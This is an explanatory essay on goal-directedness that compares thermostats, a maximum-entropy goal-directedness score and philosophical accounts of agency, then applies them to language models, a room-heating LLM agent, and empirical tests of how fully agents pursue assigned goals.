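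Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* emphasises prediction in new situations. One noughts-and-crosses program searches ahead for the best move, while another looks up each position in a table. Under the normal rules, they play identically. If someone changes the rules so that three in a row loses, the searching program plays the new game perfectly, while the table program plays it terribly. Describing a program as trying to win therefore predicts more about the first program than about the second. A thermostat is like the table program in this respect, since turning the dial is the only way to give it a new objective.

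In *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, the physicist Samengo (2017) argues that whether a system seems to have a goal depends on where the observer draws its borders. Reaching one outcome from many starting points destroys information about the start, but the basic laws of physics are reversible, so that information must go somewhere else. Her example is a gas in two connected chambers. A tiny demon opens a door only for molecules moving from right to left, until all the gas is on the left. The gas seems to have the goal of shrinking if the observer ignores the demon. But the demon's memory now records where each molecule began, so for an observer who includes it in the system, no information has disappeared and there is no such tendency.

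Samengo holds that people attribute goals when a simpler description is worth the errors it brings. If the demon worked only on weekdays, "the gas wants to shrink" would be a worse model. Even so, some borders are better than others. If we draw a border around only the air in a heated room, we can say that the air wants to be at 20 °C, but that description fails as soon as someone moves the air to another house. A border that includes the thermostat and heater gives predictions that still hold after the move.

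### A score for goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). A system scores highly for a goal if assuming that it pursues the goal predicts its behaviour much better than random guessing does.

To calculate the score, someone first chooses which variables count as the system's decisions and which utility function to test. The next step is to model agents that pursue that utility with every possible level of skill. For each average utility that is achievable, the model is the policy that achieves exactly that average and is otherwise as random as possible. This avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond its goal and its skill. The score comes from whichever of these models predicts the real system best:

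$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, meaning how likely it is to take each action in each situation, and $\Pi_U$ is the set of models. $D$ is a decision, $|D|$ is the number of options, and $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is whatever directly influences the decision. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ averages over what the system actually does. The logarithm of a predicted probability measures how good the prediction was, so the bracket compares the model's prediction with a random guess.

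Suppose a thermostat gets a cold or a warm reading, each half the time, and turns the heater on or off. The room ends up comfortable if the heater is on after a cold reading or off after a warm one. Let the utility be 1 for a comfortable room and 0 otherwise. The models are then policies that choose correctly with some probability $q$, whichever reading comes. If the real thermostat is right with probability $p$, a model's score in bits is

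$$1 + p\log_2 q + (1-p)\log_2(1-q)$$

which is highest when $q = p$. A thermostat that is always right scores 1 bit. One that is right 90% of the time scores 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits, and one that acts at random scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues give the same calculation for a mouse that moves towards cheese 80% of the time, and get 0.19 in natural units, which is about 0.28 bits.

Suppose an inducer is present half the time, and the utility is 1 if the cell's lac genes are free when there is an inducer and blocked when there isn't. A repressor that gets this right 90% of the time also scores 0.53 bits. The calculation is the same, with "inducer" in place of "cold" and "free" in place of "on".

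| System | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| Thermostat that is always right | 1 |
| Thermostat that is right 90% of the time | 0.53 |
| Repressor that is right 90% of the time | 0.53 |
| Heater that switches at random | 0 |
| Thermostat wired backwards, so always wrong | 1 |
| Heater stuck off, when half the readings are cold | 0 |
| Heater stuck off, when one reading in ten is cold | 0.53 |

Followers of Dennett count it as a virtue that the repressor and the thermostat get the same score, because the score can compare a protein with a piece of metal without requiring them to share any parts. But it also ignores everything that might distinguish them, including who built them, what they represent and whether either benefits. A caretaker who watched a thermometer and worked the switch by hand would get the same score, even if the caretaker's real aim was to keep the job.

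The score does not exclude the ball in a bowl either. If the reading is which side of the bowl the ball is on, and the decision is the direction in which it starts to roll, the ball scores a full bit because it always rolls towards the bottom. Nagel's independence condition excluded the ball, but only because that condition depends on how the ball's position and the force on it are related. Someone could refuse to call the ball's direction a decision, but nothing in the formula supports that refusal.

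The backwards thermostat scores 1 bit because its behaviour is just as predictable from the utility function as a good one's. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, since consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success, and they note that one could give such systems a negative score instead. The heater stuck off is a worse problem, because in a warm month it is right nine times out of ten without responding to anything. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on the situations in which someone observes the system, and that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they lead into different situations.

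When the goal is unknown, the method takes the highest score over a class of utility functions. If these functions could refer to the system's own actions, Shah's problem would return, since every system that acts predictably would get the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting an investigator restrict the functions to other variables, such as where the mouse ends up.

Even when utilities can depend only on the room, the score depends on how the room's possible states are divided. Suppose the room can be cold, comfortable or too hot. A utility function that ranks cold above comfortable, and comfortable above too hot, makes "off" the best choice after either reading, so the heater stuck off scores a full bit for the goal of keeping the room as cold as possible. With only two outcomes, comfortable and uncomfortable, it scored nothing when half the readings were cold.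 MacDermott and colleagues warn that such choices affect the result, and recommend treating the score as the evidence of goal-directedness that a given set of variables provides.

Their experiments used a small grid in which an agent has to reach a goal square without being blown off a cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. They also made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. This lowered the score of an agent that played perfectly, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming at the goal. Similarly, a room staying between 5 °C and 35 °C is poor evidence that it has a thermostat.

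### What can the observer not settle?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such score can be objective. They argue partly from strange cases, such as a grid with no cheese. Every path is then equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as pursuing it. The same applies if a stone replaces the mouse, or if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

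These cases are a weaker objection than Rajcic and Søgaard suggest. If nothing the system does affects the utility, the only model policy is random choice, and the score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard concede this for the missing cheese but add that zero is then the highest possible score, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed. That is true only in the sense that, on this measure, no behaviour is goal-directed at all. The more serious problem is that a low score can't show that a system has no goal. A mouse may search hard for cheese that isn't there, and a thermostat with a disconnected heater still closes its switch in the cold, yet both score zero for the outcome they seem to be aiming at.

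Their objection about detail is stronger. A mouse that runs to cheese might want this piece, any cheese, protein or an end to hunger, and each of these goals can be specified more precisely. Experiments can rule out some alternatives, as when the repressor is exposed to IPTG or a lit match is held near the thermostat, but no finite set of observations rules out all of them. If two goals predict the same behaviour in every test anyone can run, it is doubtful that a thermostat has one and not the other. For a person, the difference might still be real, because the person may intend one goal and not the other.

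Another objection is that MEG has trouble with several agents at once. If two mice each watch the other's choice before choosing, their choices form a circle of causes, which the diagrams behind MEG do not allow. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the calculations quickly become unmanageable. The problem often doesn't arise with simple regulators. If a heater and an air conditioner share a room, each responds to a temperature that the other has already affected, so an investigator can put their decisions in time order. The problem remains for mice that try to outguess each other, but it limits what anyone can calculate, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

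Rajcic and Søgaard are equally doubtful about looking for goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple linear neural networks on one of two sorting tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that goals aren't directly encoded, because many different arrangements of weights can serve the same goal.

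The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because sorting points into two groups is a task but isn't obviously a goal in any sense that a thermostat's regulation would be. Raw weights are also a poor place to look, since many sets of weights in a linear network with several layers produce exactly the same rule. Multiplying the layers together recovers that rule, and a probe that did this first might well have told the tasks apart. Similarly, nobody could read a thermostat's set point from a list of its atoms' positions, but an electrician could find it by examining the dial and the contact.

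Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score describes how well a model fits a system, and that the model includes choices that the system doesn't determine. That doesn't make the answer a matter of opinion, because two people who agree on the readings, the decisions and the possible outcomes will calculate the same score for the same thermostat. People may still disagree about whether a warm month is a fair test, or whether "too hot" should count as a separate outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if people state their assumptions. They would rather study how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations with many agents, but whoever builds the simulation still has to decide what to disturb and what to record.

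## Do language models meet any of these conditions?

People agree about how a thermostat works, so if they disagree about its goals, they disagree only about what a goal is. When they disagree about a language model's goals, they may also be talking about different systems, because "language model" can mean a network that continues text, a chatbot that developers made by training that network further, or a program that repeatedly calls the chatbot and carries out the actions it writes down.

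Published opinions cover every combination of answers for thermostats and language models. The online encyclopedia entry *Goal-Directed Agency*, from Orange Pill Wiki, reports that the psychologist Michael Tomasello grants goals to thermostats and denies them to language models. The philosopher Patrick Butlin takes nearly the opposite view in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), where he denies that a thermostat is an agent but argues that programs trained by trial and reward are. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, sets a condition that neither a thermostat nor a language model could meet. Yudkowsky and Soares see "wantlike" behaviour in thermostats, animals and AIs, in increasing degrees.

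### How a language model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. It converts each token in a text into a long list of numbers and revises these lists over many layers of calculation. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain that a mechanism called attention lets each token's list take in information from other tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can link "it" to "class". The result is a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text $w_1, \dots, w_n$ is therefore

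$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

The model's weights are the numbers that determine these calculations. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a program shows the model existing text and compares its predictions with the actual next token. The error is $-\log_2 P(\text{actual token})$, which is 3 bits if the model gave that token a probability of one eighth, and 1 bit if it gave it one half. The program then changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein use the first sentence of *Anna Karenina* as an example. After enough training, the model gives a high probability to "way" after "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own".

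Pretraining on trillions of words produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but unreliable at following instructions. Developers then train it on examples of good responses to requests. Next, in a form of reinforcement learning, people or other models rate the model's own responses, and a program changes the weights to make highly rated responses more likely. Many recent models are also trained to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

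### Three systems and their loops

A base model's output becomes part of its next input, so there is a loop, but the loop may contain only text. For example, a caretaker's log might begin with a room at 17 °C at eight o'clock with the heater on full, and at 17.5 °C half an hour later. A base model given this log will probably continue it with rising temperatures until the room is comfortable, and then write that the caretaker turned the heater down. The model invents these later temperatures, so opening a window in a real room would not change them.

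The loop through the text also doesn't necessarily correct mistakes. If a careless caretaker wrote the log so far, the model is likely to continue it with careless entries, and each one makes the next more likely.

Pretraining involves negative feedback, because prediction errors change the weights in ways that reduce later errors. But the model's predictions don't affect which text it sees next. In reinforcement learning, the model produces the text that the raters score, so what it writes affects how its weights change. Both loops stop when training ends and the developers fix the weights. A trained chatbot can still be part of a loop with its user, because a user who replies that an answer was wrong changes the chatbot's next input.

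A language-model agent has a further loop that runs through the outside world. A program gives the model an instruction and a description of some tools, such as a web browser or a heater control. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026) contrasts this arrangement with early uses of language models, in which the model gave one answer to one prompt.

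People can put such a program around any language model, including a base model. If a program stopped our log-writing model after each heater setting, applied that setting to a real heater and inserted the room's real temperature into the log, the model would be controlling the room's temperature. Whether a model is an agent in this sense depends on how people use it, so a base model, which is defined by its training, can be one.

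### An agent that heats a room

A language model agent could be given the instruction "Keep the room at 20 °C", a thermometer and an 8 kW heater. Every half hour, the agent's program runs the model, which reads the thermometer and chooses a heater power. As in earlier examples, the room loses 200 watts for every degree it is warmer than the outdoors. Warming the room by one degree takes 2 kilowatt-hours of heat.

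When it is 0 °C outside, 4 kW of heating keeps the room at 20 °C. If the outdoor temperature drops to -10 °C, the room loses 6 kW and gains only 4, so it cools by about a degree an hour, and the next reading is 19.5 °C. If the model then chooses 8 kW, the room returns to about 20 °C in half an hour. Unlike an ordinary thermostat, the model now has a record, in its text, that the room lost half a degree at 4 kW and gained half a degree at 8 kW. These readings suggest that 6 kW will hold the temperature steady, which is correct.

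*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) describes a small system that controlled two real heaters. A language-model agent proposed power settings, and a validation agent checked whether each proposal would bring the average temperature closer to the set point. If a proposal failed, the first agent proposed another. After a fixed number of rounds, the system applied the best proposal available.

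Putting a language model in a feedback loop does not ensure that it controls well. *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (2026) compared two versions of a small language model on a heating task, inside the same surrounding program. The version trained for the task with reinforcement learning closely followed an expert's rules, but the version without that training reached only 39.5% accuracy.

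### Where is the set point?

We can look for the agent's set point by changing one part at a time, as we could with a thermostat. If we change "20" to "22" in the instruction, the room moves towards the new temperature, so the instruction works like the thermostat's dial. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) represents such an instruction as a variable in the controller's equations that can change while the system is running.

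An instruction to a language model depends on the model's weights for its effect, much as a thermostat's dial depends on its wiring. A base model might continue "Keep the room at 20 °C" with another clause of a tenancy agreement. After further training, the model usually treats the sentence as something to carry out, even though its weights don't specify 20 °C in particular.

The surrounding program can also contain a set point. In the system with two heaters, the validation step compares each proposal with a target temperature. If that step worked reliably without a language model, a random number generator could replace the model that makes the proposals, and the temperature would still tend towards the target, though probably less smoothly. The more of the checking the program does, the weaker the case that the goal belongs to the model.

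Some agents keep their goals in files. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes agents in a simulated town called Smallville, each with a language model and a written record of its beliefs, desires, plans and observations. If an agent that controlled heating could edit such a file, it could change its own target temperature, which a thermostat cannot do.

The effect of deleting the instruction depends on what else is in the text. At the start, a model with a thermometer and a heater but no instruction might do nothing, ask what to do, or choose a temperature that people usually find comfortable. After a day, the text would contain dozens of entries in which the heater's power went up below 20 °C and down above it. The model could infer the target from these and carry on. To remove the set point completely, someone would also have to delete the log and any copy in a file or in the program.

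The thermostat and the agent also differ when the heater fails. The thermostat's contact stays closed and nothing else happens. The agent's log would show the room cooling at the highest setting, and a model can infer from it that the heater is broken. It could then tell the householder, or switch on a fan heater if it had the tools. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar step up from thermostats to animals. A beaver whose first twigs are rotten can probably learn to look for different ones, and they contrast this flexibility with a spider's more fixed recipe for a web.

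If someone secretly connected the heater control to an air conditioner, a thermostat would keep cooling a cold room indefinitely. The agent might cope even with this change, because its log would record that the room got colder whenever the power went up, and the model could then reverse its choices. Nothing in the agent's construction rules this out, but experiments would be needed to find out whether a particular agent would do it.

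### Compensation

With working tools, the heating agent meets the behavioural conditions at least as well as a thermostat. It reaches 20 °C from different starting points and returns there after a disturbance. It also meets Nagel's conditions, for the same reasons as a thermostat. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a scientist who records gas use and temperature in a house with a thermostat. Over a winter's day the gas use varies but the temperature doesn't, so the scientist wrongly concludes that burning gas has no effect on the house's temperature. An outside observer would find the same pattern if the agent controlled the heating.

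If feedback gives a thermostat a goal, it is hard to see why no system built on a language model would have one. In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, Tomasello (2025) suggests that AI researchers could learn from the increasingly complex kinds of agent that evolved on the way to humans. In a passage from his book, quoted in emptywheel's *Free Will, Agency, And Evolution*, he distinguishes agents by their "feedback control organization", in which an individual directs its behaviour towards goals. According to Orange Pill Wiki, a thermostat qualifies because it has a target, perceives the temperature, compares the two and acts to reduce the difference.

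A chatbot that answers one question and stops does none of this, so Tomasello's reported contrast is fair for that case. The heating agent does all four things. The fact that a person sets the agent's target doesn't support the contrast, because a person sets the thermostat's target too. Nor does the fact that the model only produces text while the program supplies the feedback, because a bimetallic strip only bends and also needs a heater and a room to regulate anything.

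In 2026, one instruction to a language model agent can start work that lasts for days, and most of the "prompts" after the first are results of the agent's own actions. People often say that language models only respond to prompts, which is a poor description of these agents. So is the philosopher Leonard Dung's 2024 assessment, as reported by Millière and Buckner. He gave language models a low score for autonomy because they need prompts from outside, and a low score for efficacy because they can't act directly on the physical world. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* notes that language models could at first only converse, but developers soon removed that limitation.

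The model still does nothing between calls, and somebody has to start the program. But somebody also has to install a thermostat, which then only responds to the temperature. If only responding to inputs ruled out having a goal, it would rule out thermostats too.

Without tools, a model can compensate only within its text or through its user. A base model might adjust the words of a line so that it still ends in a suitable rhyme. One could test this by forcing an unexpected word into the middle of the line and checking whether the model still reaches the rhyme. But there is no obvious outcome that a base model tends towards across all the texts it could write.

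### Representation

On the representational account, a system has a goal only if a state that represents the outcome also helps choose the action. The heating agent's goal is written down in plain words, so in one sense the agent represents it, but this alone does not meet the condition. A note on the wall reading "Keep this room at 20 °C" also represents a goal without having one.

A version of the test for rats makes the difference clearer. Suppose someone messages the agent that the room contains cheese that will spoil above 15 °C, without mentioning the heater. If the agent turned the heater down, or asked the householder whether the cheese or the temperature mattered more, it would be combining a new fact about the outcome with the information it already had about the heater's effect. The thermostat can't do this. But passing the test would also suggest that the agent's goal had never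 simply been 20 °C, because it would have given up that temperature for something else the householder wanted.

The philosopher Iwan Williams asks whether states inside a language model could be intentions. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast episode *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, he explains that a belief that there is beer in the fridge is supposed to match the world, while an intention to put beer there leads someone to change the world to match it. Williams therefore looks for states that direct what a model does, take part in planning and involve some commitment to the plan. He finds that current models resemble people with intentions in some of these respects and fall short in others. He also doubts that the question has a clean yes or no answer, since a system can have some features of intentions without having the rest.

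There is good evidence that language models can plan ahead in their text. Maar et al. (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, altered models' internal activity at the end of one line of verse and found that this changed both the rhyme at the end of the next line and the words leading up to it. They found this in models with as few as a billion weights. An internal state that affects both the ending and the words leading up to it does part of what an intention does. It is less clear that anything in the model amounts to commitment, such as a tendency to keep a plan unless there is good reason to change it.

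A model can represent the world without having a goal about it. Othello-GPT, for example, was trained to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, a separate program could read the state of the board from the model's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers changed the model's representation of a square, its predictions changed to suit the altered board. But Millière and Buckner say there is no evidence that the model searches for a way to win.

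Base models can similarly represent goals that belong to somebody else. When a model continues a story about a thief, it helps to track what the thief wants. If the next paragraph is about a detective, the model has to track a different goal. A biographer can represent Napoleon's ambitions without sharing them. Likewise, finding a representation of a goal inside a model doesn't show that the model has that goal. The goal also has to guide what the model does in its own right.

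On teleosemantic accounts, what a state represents also depends on what training selected it for. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models' training involves the right kind of selection. Millière and Buckner describe a narrower version, which Millière developed with Dimitri Coelho Mollo. Predicting the next token may select only for tracking text, but later training rewards answers for being true, so it can select for tracking the world. If so, further training might turn a state that tracked the word "temperature" into one that tracked temperature. Perhaps the heating agent's model then represents the warmth of the room, even though it has no sense of touch.

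A system may not need to represent a goal to have one. Perner and Doherty point out that we can describe a plant that turns towards the light as having a goal, even though no explicit representation of that goal directs its behaviour. Anyone who accepts this can grant the heating agent a goal without looking inside the model.

### A history of reward

Dretske's theory of agency required a system to learn to respond to something because its internal states carried information about that thing. Butlin thinks this counts too many systems as agents. AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, learned to answer "panda" in response to a certain pattern of internal activity because that pattern occurred with pictures of pandas. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions. But it only labels one picture after another, and Butlin says it has a function but no goal.

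Butlin instead proposes that an agent must have learned to produce outputs for their instrumental value, meaning what they make possible later. AlexNet could not learn this, because each correct label was independent of the labels before it. In reinforcement learning, however, an action affects the situation the learner faces next, so an action that earns nothing now may lead to a reward later.

One method that Butlin describes, called Q-learning, shows how a reward can reach an earlier action. The program keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each action it calculates

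$$\delta = R + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

and moves $Q(s,a)$ some way in the direction of $\delta$. Here $R$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the new situation, $a'$ is the best action there, and $\gamma$ is a number that reduces the value of later rewards.

Suppose a heating controller receives a reward of 1 if the house is warm at seven, which requires heating at both five and six. All its estimates start at zero, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and each update adds half of $\delta$ to the estimate. On the first morning it happens to heat at both hours, heating at six leads to the reward, so $\delta$ is 1 and the estimate for heating at six rises to 0.5. The estimate for heating at five stays at zero. On the next such morning, heating at five leads to a situation whose best action has an estimated value of 0.5, so $\delta$ is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the estimate for heating at five rises to 0.225. The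 controller comes to heat at five because doing so makes it possible for the house to be warm at seven.

Butlin denies that base models are agents. In pretraining, a model's predictions don't affect what it reads next, so it can't learn to choose a word for the sake of what it could write later. When people use base models to write long texts, each word does affect the next input, but the models have not learned to exploit this. Some translation programs compare several whole sentences before choosing one. Butlin doesn't think this makes them agents either, because they don't choose the sentence for its effect on later inputs.

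Butlin does not say whether models become agents when reinforcement learning follows pretraining, and the answer seems to depend on what counts as one output. If it is a whole response that gets a single score, the training resembles a bandit problem, in which the learner's choices earn rewards but don't change the situation it faces next. Butlin says that programs for such problems are generally not agents. If each token is an output, the training seems to meet his condition, because each token changes the next input and the score evaluates the whole sequence. The case is clearest when developers train a model on tasks with many steps, where using one tool well makes later steps possible.

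Millière and Buckner report that Butlin's test, in later work from 2025, arguably covers many language-model agents, especially those trained on human preferences and those with added memory and reflection. However, Butlin separates agency from desire. To have desires, an agent would also have to use goals in practical reasoning and acquire a coherent set of them through learning, whereas designers specify the goals of most agents.

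On Butlin's view, fixing a system's weights doesn't end its agency, because agency depends on how the system's outputs came about. Developers often train one model to imitate another's answers. If the original learned by reinforcement and the imitator by copying, only the original is an agent on Butlin's account, even if both control the heater in exactly the same way. He accepts this awkward consequence, as he accepts that an accidental copy of a person would not at first be an agent. His account reasonably explains why the two models behave as they do, but it is less useful for predicting what either will do when the heater breaks.

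van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, want a history that belongs to the individual. They say that what an agent does must always depend on what it has itself learned and achieved, as well as on its abilities and its environment. A cat that has taken to pushing mugs off tables meets this condition. A single-celled organism doesn't, in their view, because its reactions depend on what kind of organism it is. They concluded that the language models of the time were not agents, but that one could perhaps build an agent by combining Smallville's memory files with tools for acting on the world. Many current agents have both. Our heating agent has at least the beginnings of such a history, since two copies of it in different houses would build up different logs and might treat the next cold night differently.

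### Self-maintenance

Jaeger thinks that all of this misses the main difference between organisms and machines. An organism continually makes its own parts, and its first goal, which nobody had to give it, is to keep doing so. An algorithm acts on behalf of the person or organisation that supplied its task, data and computer. Jaeger thinks this applies to language models as much as to any other program, because people also set them the task of predicting text.

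In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) reach a similar conclusion by applying the general conditions for agency that Barandiaran and colleagues had proposed. They argue that a language model fails the individuality condition because it doesn't produce itself through its own activity, and the normativity condition because it doesn't generate its own norms. They call language models "interlocutor automata" and are more interested in the kinds of agency that people and models produce together.

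These verdicts seem right about self-maintenance. If the heating agent lets the room freeze, its weights don't change, and the computer may even run better in the cold. An agent that works for days might restart a crashed program or clear disk space so that it can continue, a little like the weather station that keeps its own battery warm. But the agent doesn't make the chips or electricity it runs on, and people maintain both.

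Jaeger's argument that the goals come from outside is weaker, because a goal can come from someone else and still be one's own, as when a patient takes up running on a doctor's advice. He also says that algorithms exist in a "small world" where every problem is already well defined, so they cannot deal with vague ones. Goldstein and Levinstein describe current coding agents breaking a broad objective into smaller ones, testing their work and changing the plan when it fails, which is evidence against this. Jaeger could reply that a person still supplied the objective, but that returns to his argument about where goals come from and leaves self-manufacture as the only difference between the agent and a living thing.

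### Description

A description in terms of goals is more useful for the heating agent than for a thermostat. A short rule that mentions no goal, "on below 20 °C, off above", already describes the thermostat. Nobody could predict the agent's next heater setting by working through billions of weights by hand, but "it will do what keeps the room at 20 °C" gives a good prediction at once. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum post that applies Dennett's idea to language models, similarly contrasts a chatbot with a hammer. We only need to know what a hammer is for, but knowing that a chatbot is made of neural network layers hardly helps to predict what it will say.

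The post adds that the best models write text practically indistinguishable from a person's. This is weaker support for attributing goals to them. A base model can write one paragraph that sounds like a determined campaigner and then another that sounds like the campaigner's opponent. Attributing a goal helps predict each paragraph, but only because the model is continuing what such a writer would say.

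Goldstein and Levinstein consider it an open question whether language models have stable enough dispositions to act. They note that coding agents often make an explicit plan and follow it over many steps, but that users specify these agents' goals and each session starts without memories of earlier ones. They also cite Millière's argument that current training methods give models only shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt, not a real ability to deliberate about norms. They add that an agent's behaviour comes from pretraining, later training, its developers' instructions and its users' requests, with no clear order of priority among them. The lack of memory is less of a problem for agents that keep files between sessions. The lack of clear priority is a bigger problem, because if the developer tells the agent to save energy and the householder asks for 20 °C, there may be no settled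 fact about which goal the agent has until it has to choose.

Goldstein and Levinstein think that instability is probably the most serious threat, because a small change in the wording of a request can lead to very different behaviour. It shouldn't count against an agent that it heats the room to 22 °C after the instruction changes from 20 to 22, since a thermostat does the same when someone turns the dial. It would be more worrying if "Keep the room at 20 °C" and "The room should stay at 20 °C" produced different temperatures, because a system with a goal should respond in the same way to two instructions that set the same target.

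They offer two replies to the worry. Each session might be a separate agent with its own goals, so that the one playing chess wants to win and the one writing poetry has no interest in chess. Or all the sessions might share a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, which calls for different behaviour in each. The first reply fits the heating agent better, because its log and instruction make it regulate this room rather than another. But the second could also be true, if the agent regulates the temperature to please the householder.

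| Account | Base model | Model further trained by reinforcement | Room-heating agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Only within its text | Within its text, and in conversation through the user's replies | Yes, while its instruction and tools work |
| Representation | It can represent the goals of writers and characters, which need not be its own | Partly, since some internal states guide later words, but commitment is doubtful | Yes, if the written goal guides its choices |
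| History | A function but no goal, according to Butlin | Probably yes, if training rewarded sequences of outputs | Yes, if its model had that kind of training or it learns from its own results |
| Self-maintenance | No | No | No |
| Description | Useful within a single text | Useful within a conversation, less clearly across conversations | Yes, and more useful than for a thermostat |

Two accounts may both imply that the heating agent has a goal but differ on what that goal is. On the behavioural account, the goal is a room at 20 °C. On Butlin's, it is whatever reinforcement learning rewarded, such as a high rating, and the model learned to follow instructions because doing so led to that goal. These goals usually call for the same heater setting, but they could call for different ones if the householder wrote that everyone was leaving for a month and didn't mention the heating. An agent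 whose goal was 20 °C would keep warming the empty room, while one whose goal was the householder's approval would probably turn the heater down or ask what to do.

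## What have tests of language-model agents found?

An agent that turns the heater down in an empty house might be failing at one goal, succeeding at another, or simply bad at heating rooms. Experiments on agents' goals have to distinguish these possibilities. In most of these experiments, a prompt gives the agent a goal, and the researchers measure how fully or how persistently the agent pursues it. Some also examine the model's internal workings.

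### Ability and effort

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate lack of ability from failure to use it. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. If $R$ is the average result on a task, the score is

$$GD = \frac{R_{agent} - R_{random}}{R_{able} - R_{random}}$$

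where $R_{able}$ is the result the model would get by making full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means the model did no better than chance.

The agents worked with three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The agents could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error of about 10%. A single reading of a 9 cm block is typically off by about 0.9 cm, and the average of nine readings is typically off by about 0.3 cm.

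With five blocks, stacking two at random gives a tower of 15 cm on average, and stacking the two tallest gives one of 17.5 cm. Suppose a model can measure well enough to average 17 cm but averages only 16. Its score is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5. A model that measures less accurately and can average only 16 cm scores 1 if it reaches that average.

Everitt and colleagues estimated what a model could do by testing it on each part of the task separately. They asked it only to estimate the height of one block, recorded its errors, and simulated the towers it would build if it made errors of that size when choosing blocks. In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the harder versions, it also had to build the towers while the program sometimes replaced its move with a random one or interrupted it with a passage from Wikipedia.

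A study in the spring of 2025 tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, and three of the readings were above 10 cm, the maximum block height. The model wrote that it should probably measure again, but it did not, and it built a poor pair of towers.

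The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task. Except for the Gemini models, the order also largely matched how readily they rebuilt a fallen tower. This is some evidence that a model has a stable tendency to try hard or not, whatever the prompt. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they stayed well below what its abilities allowed.

The test suits a behavioural account of goals, and it improves on counting successes because it distinguishes lack of ability from lack of a goal. But it can't show why a model didn't use its full ability. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that measures only once may therefore be balancing two goals rather than pursuing one weakly. The score also depends on the model using its full ability on the separate parts. If it doesn't,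 the test underestimates its ability and so overestimates its effort.

### A maze with useless keys

Success in a maze is easier to judge, because a standard search program can work out the best move from every square. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the moves of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, with the best moves. The model saw a map of the whole maze as text and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. The mazes ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to narrow corridors.

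The model made an optimal move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. It made no mistakes on open floors, but only 67% of its moves were optimal in the mazes with the most walls. Arghal and colleagues then reflected, rotated or transposed the mazes, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes don't alter the difficulty, and none made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance. So the model had not merely learned to favour, say, the top right-hand corner, which is good evidence of plasticity.

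The results were more mixed in mazes with keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. In mazes with a key but no door, it still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The 75% figure is less serious than it sounds, because only about 3% of moves were non-optimal, and if the key lies in the opposite direction from the goal, almost any wrong move leads towards it.

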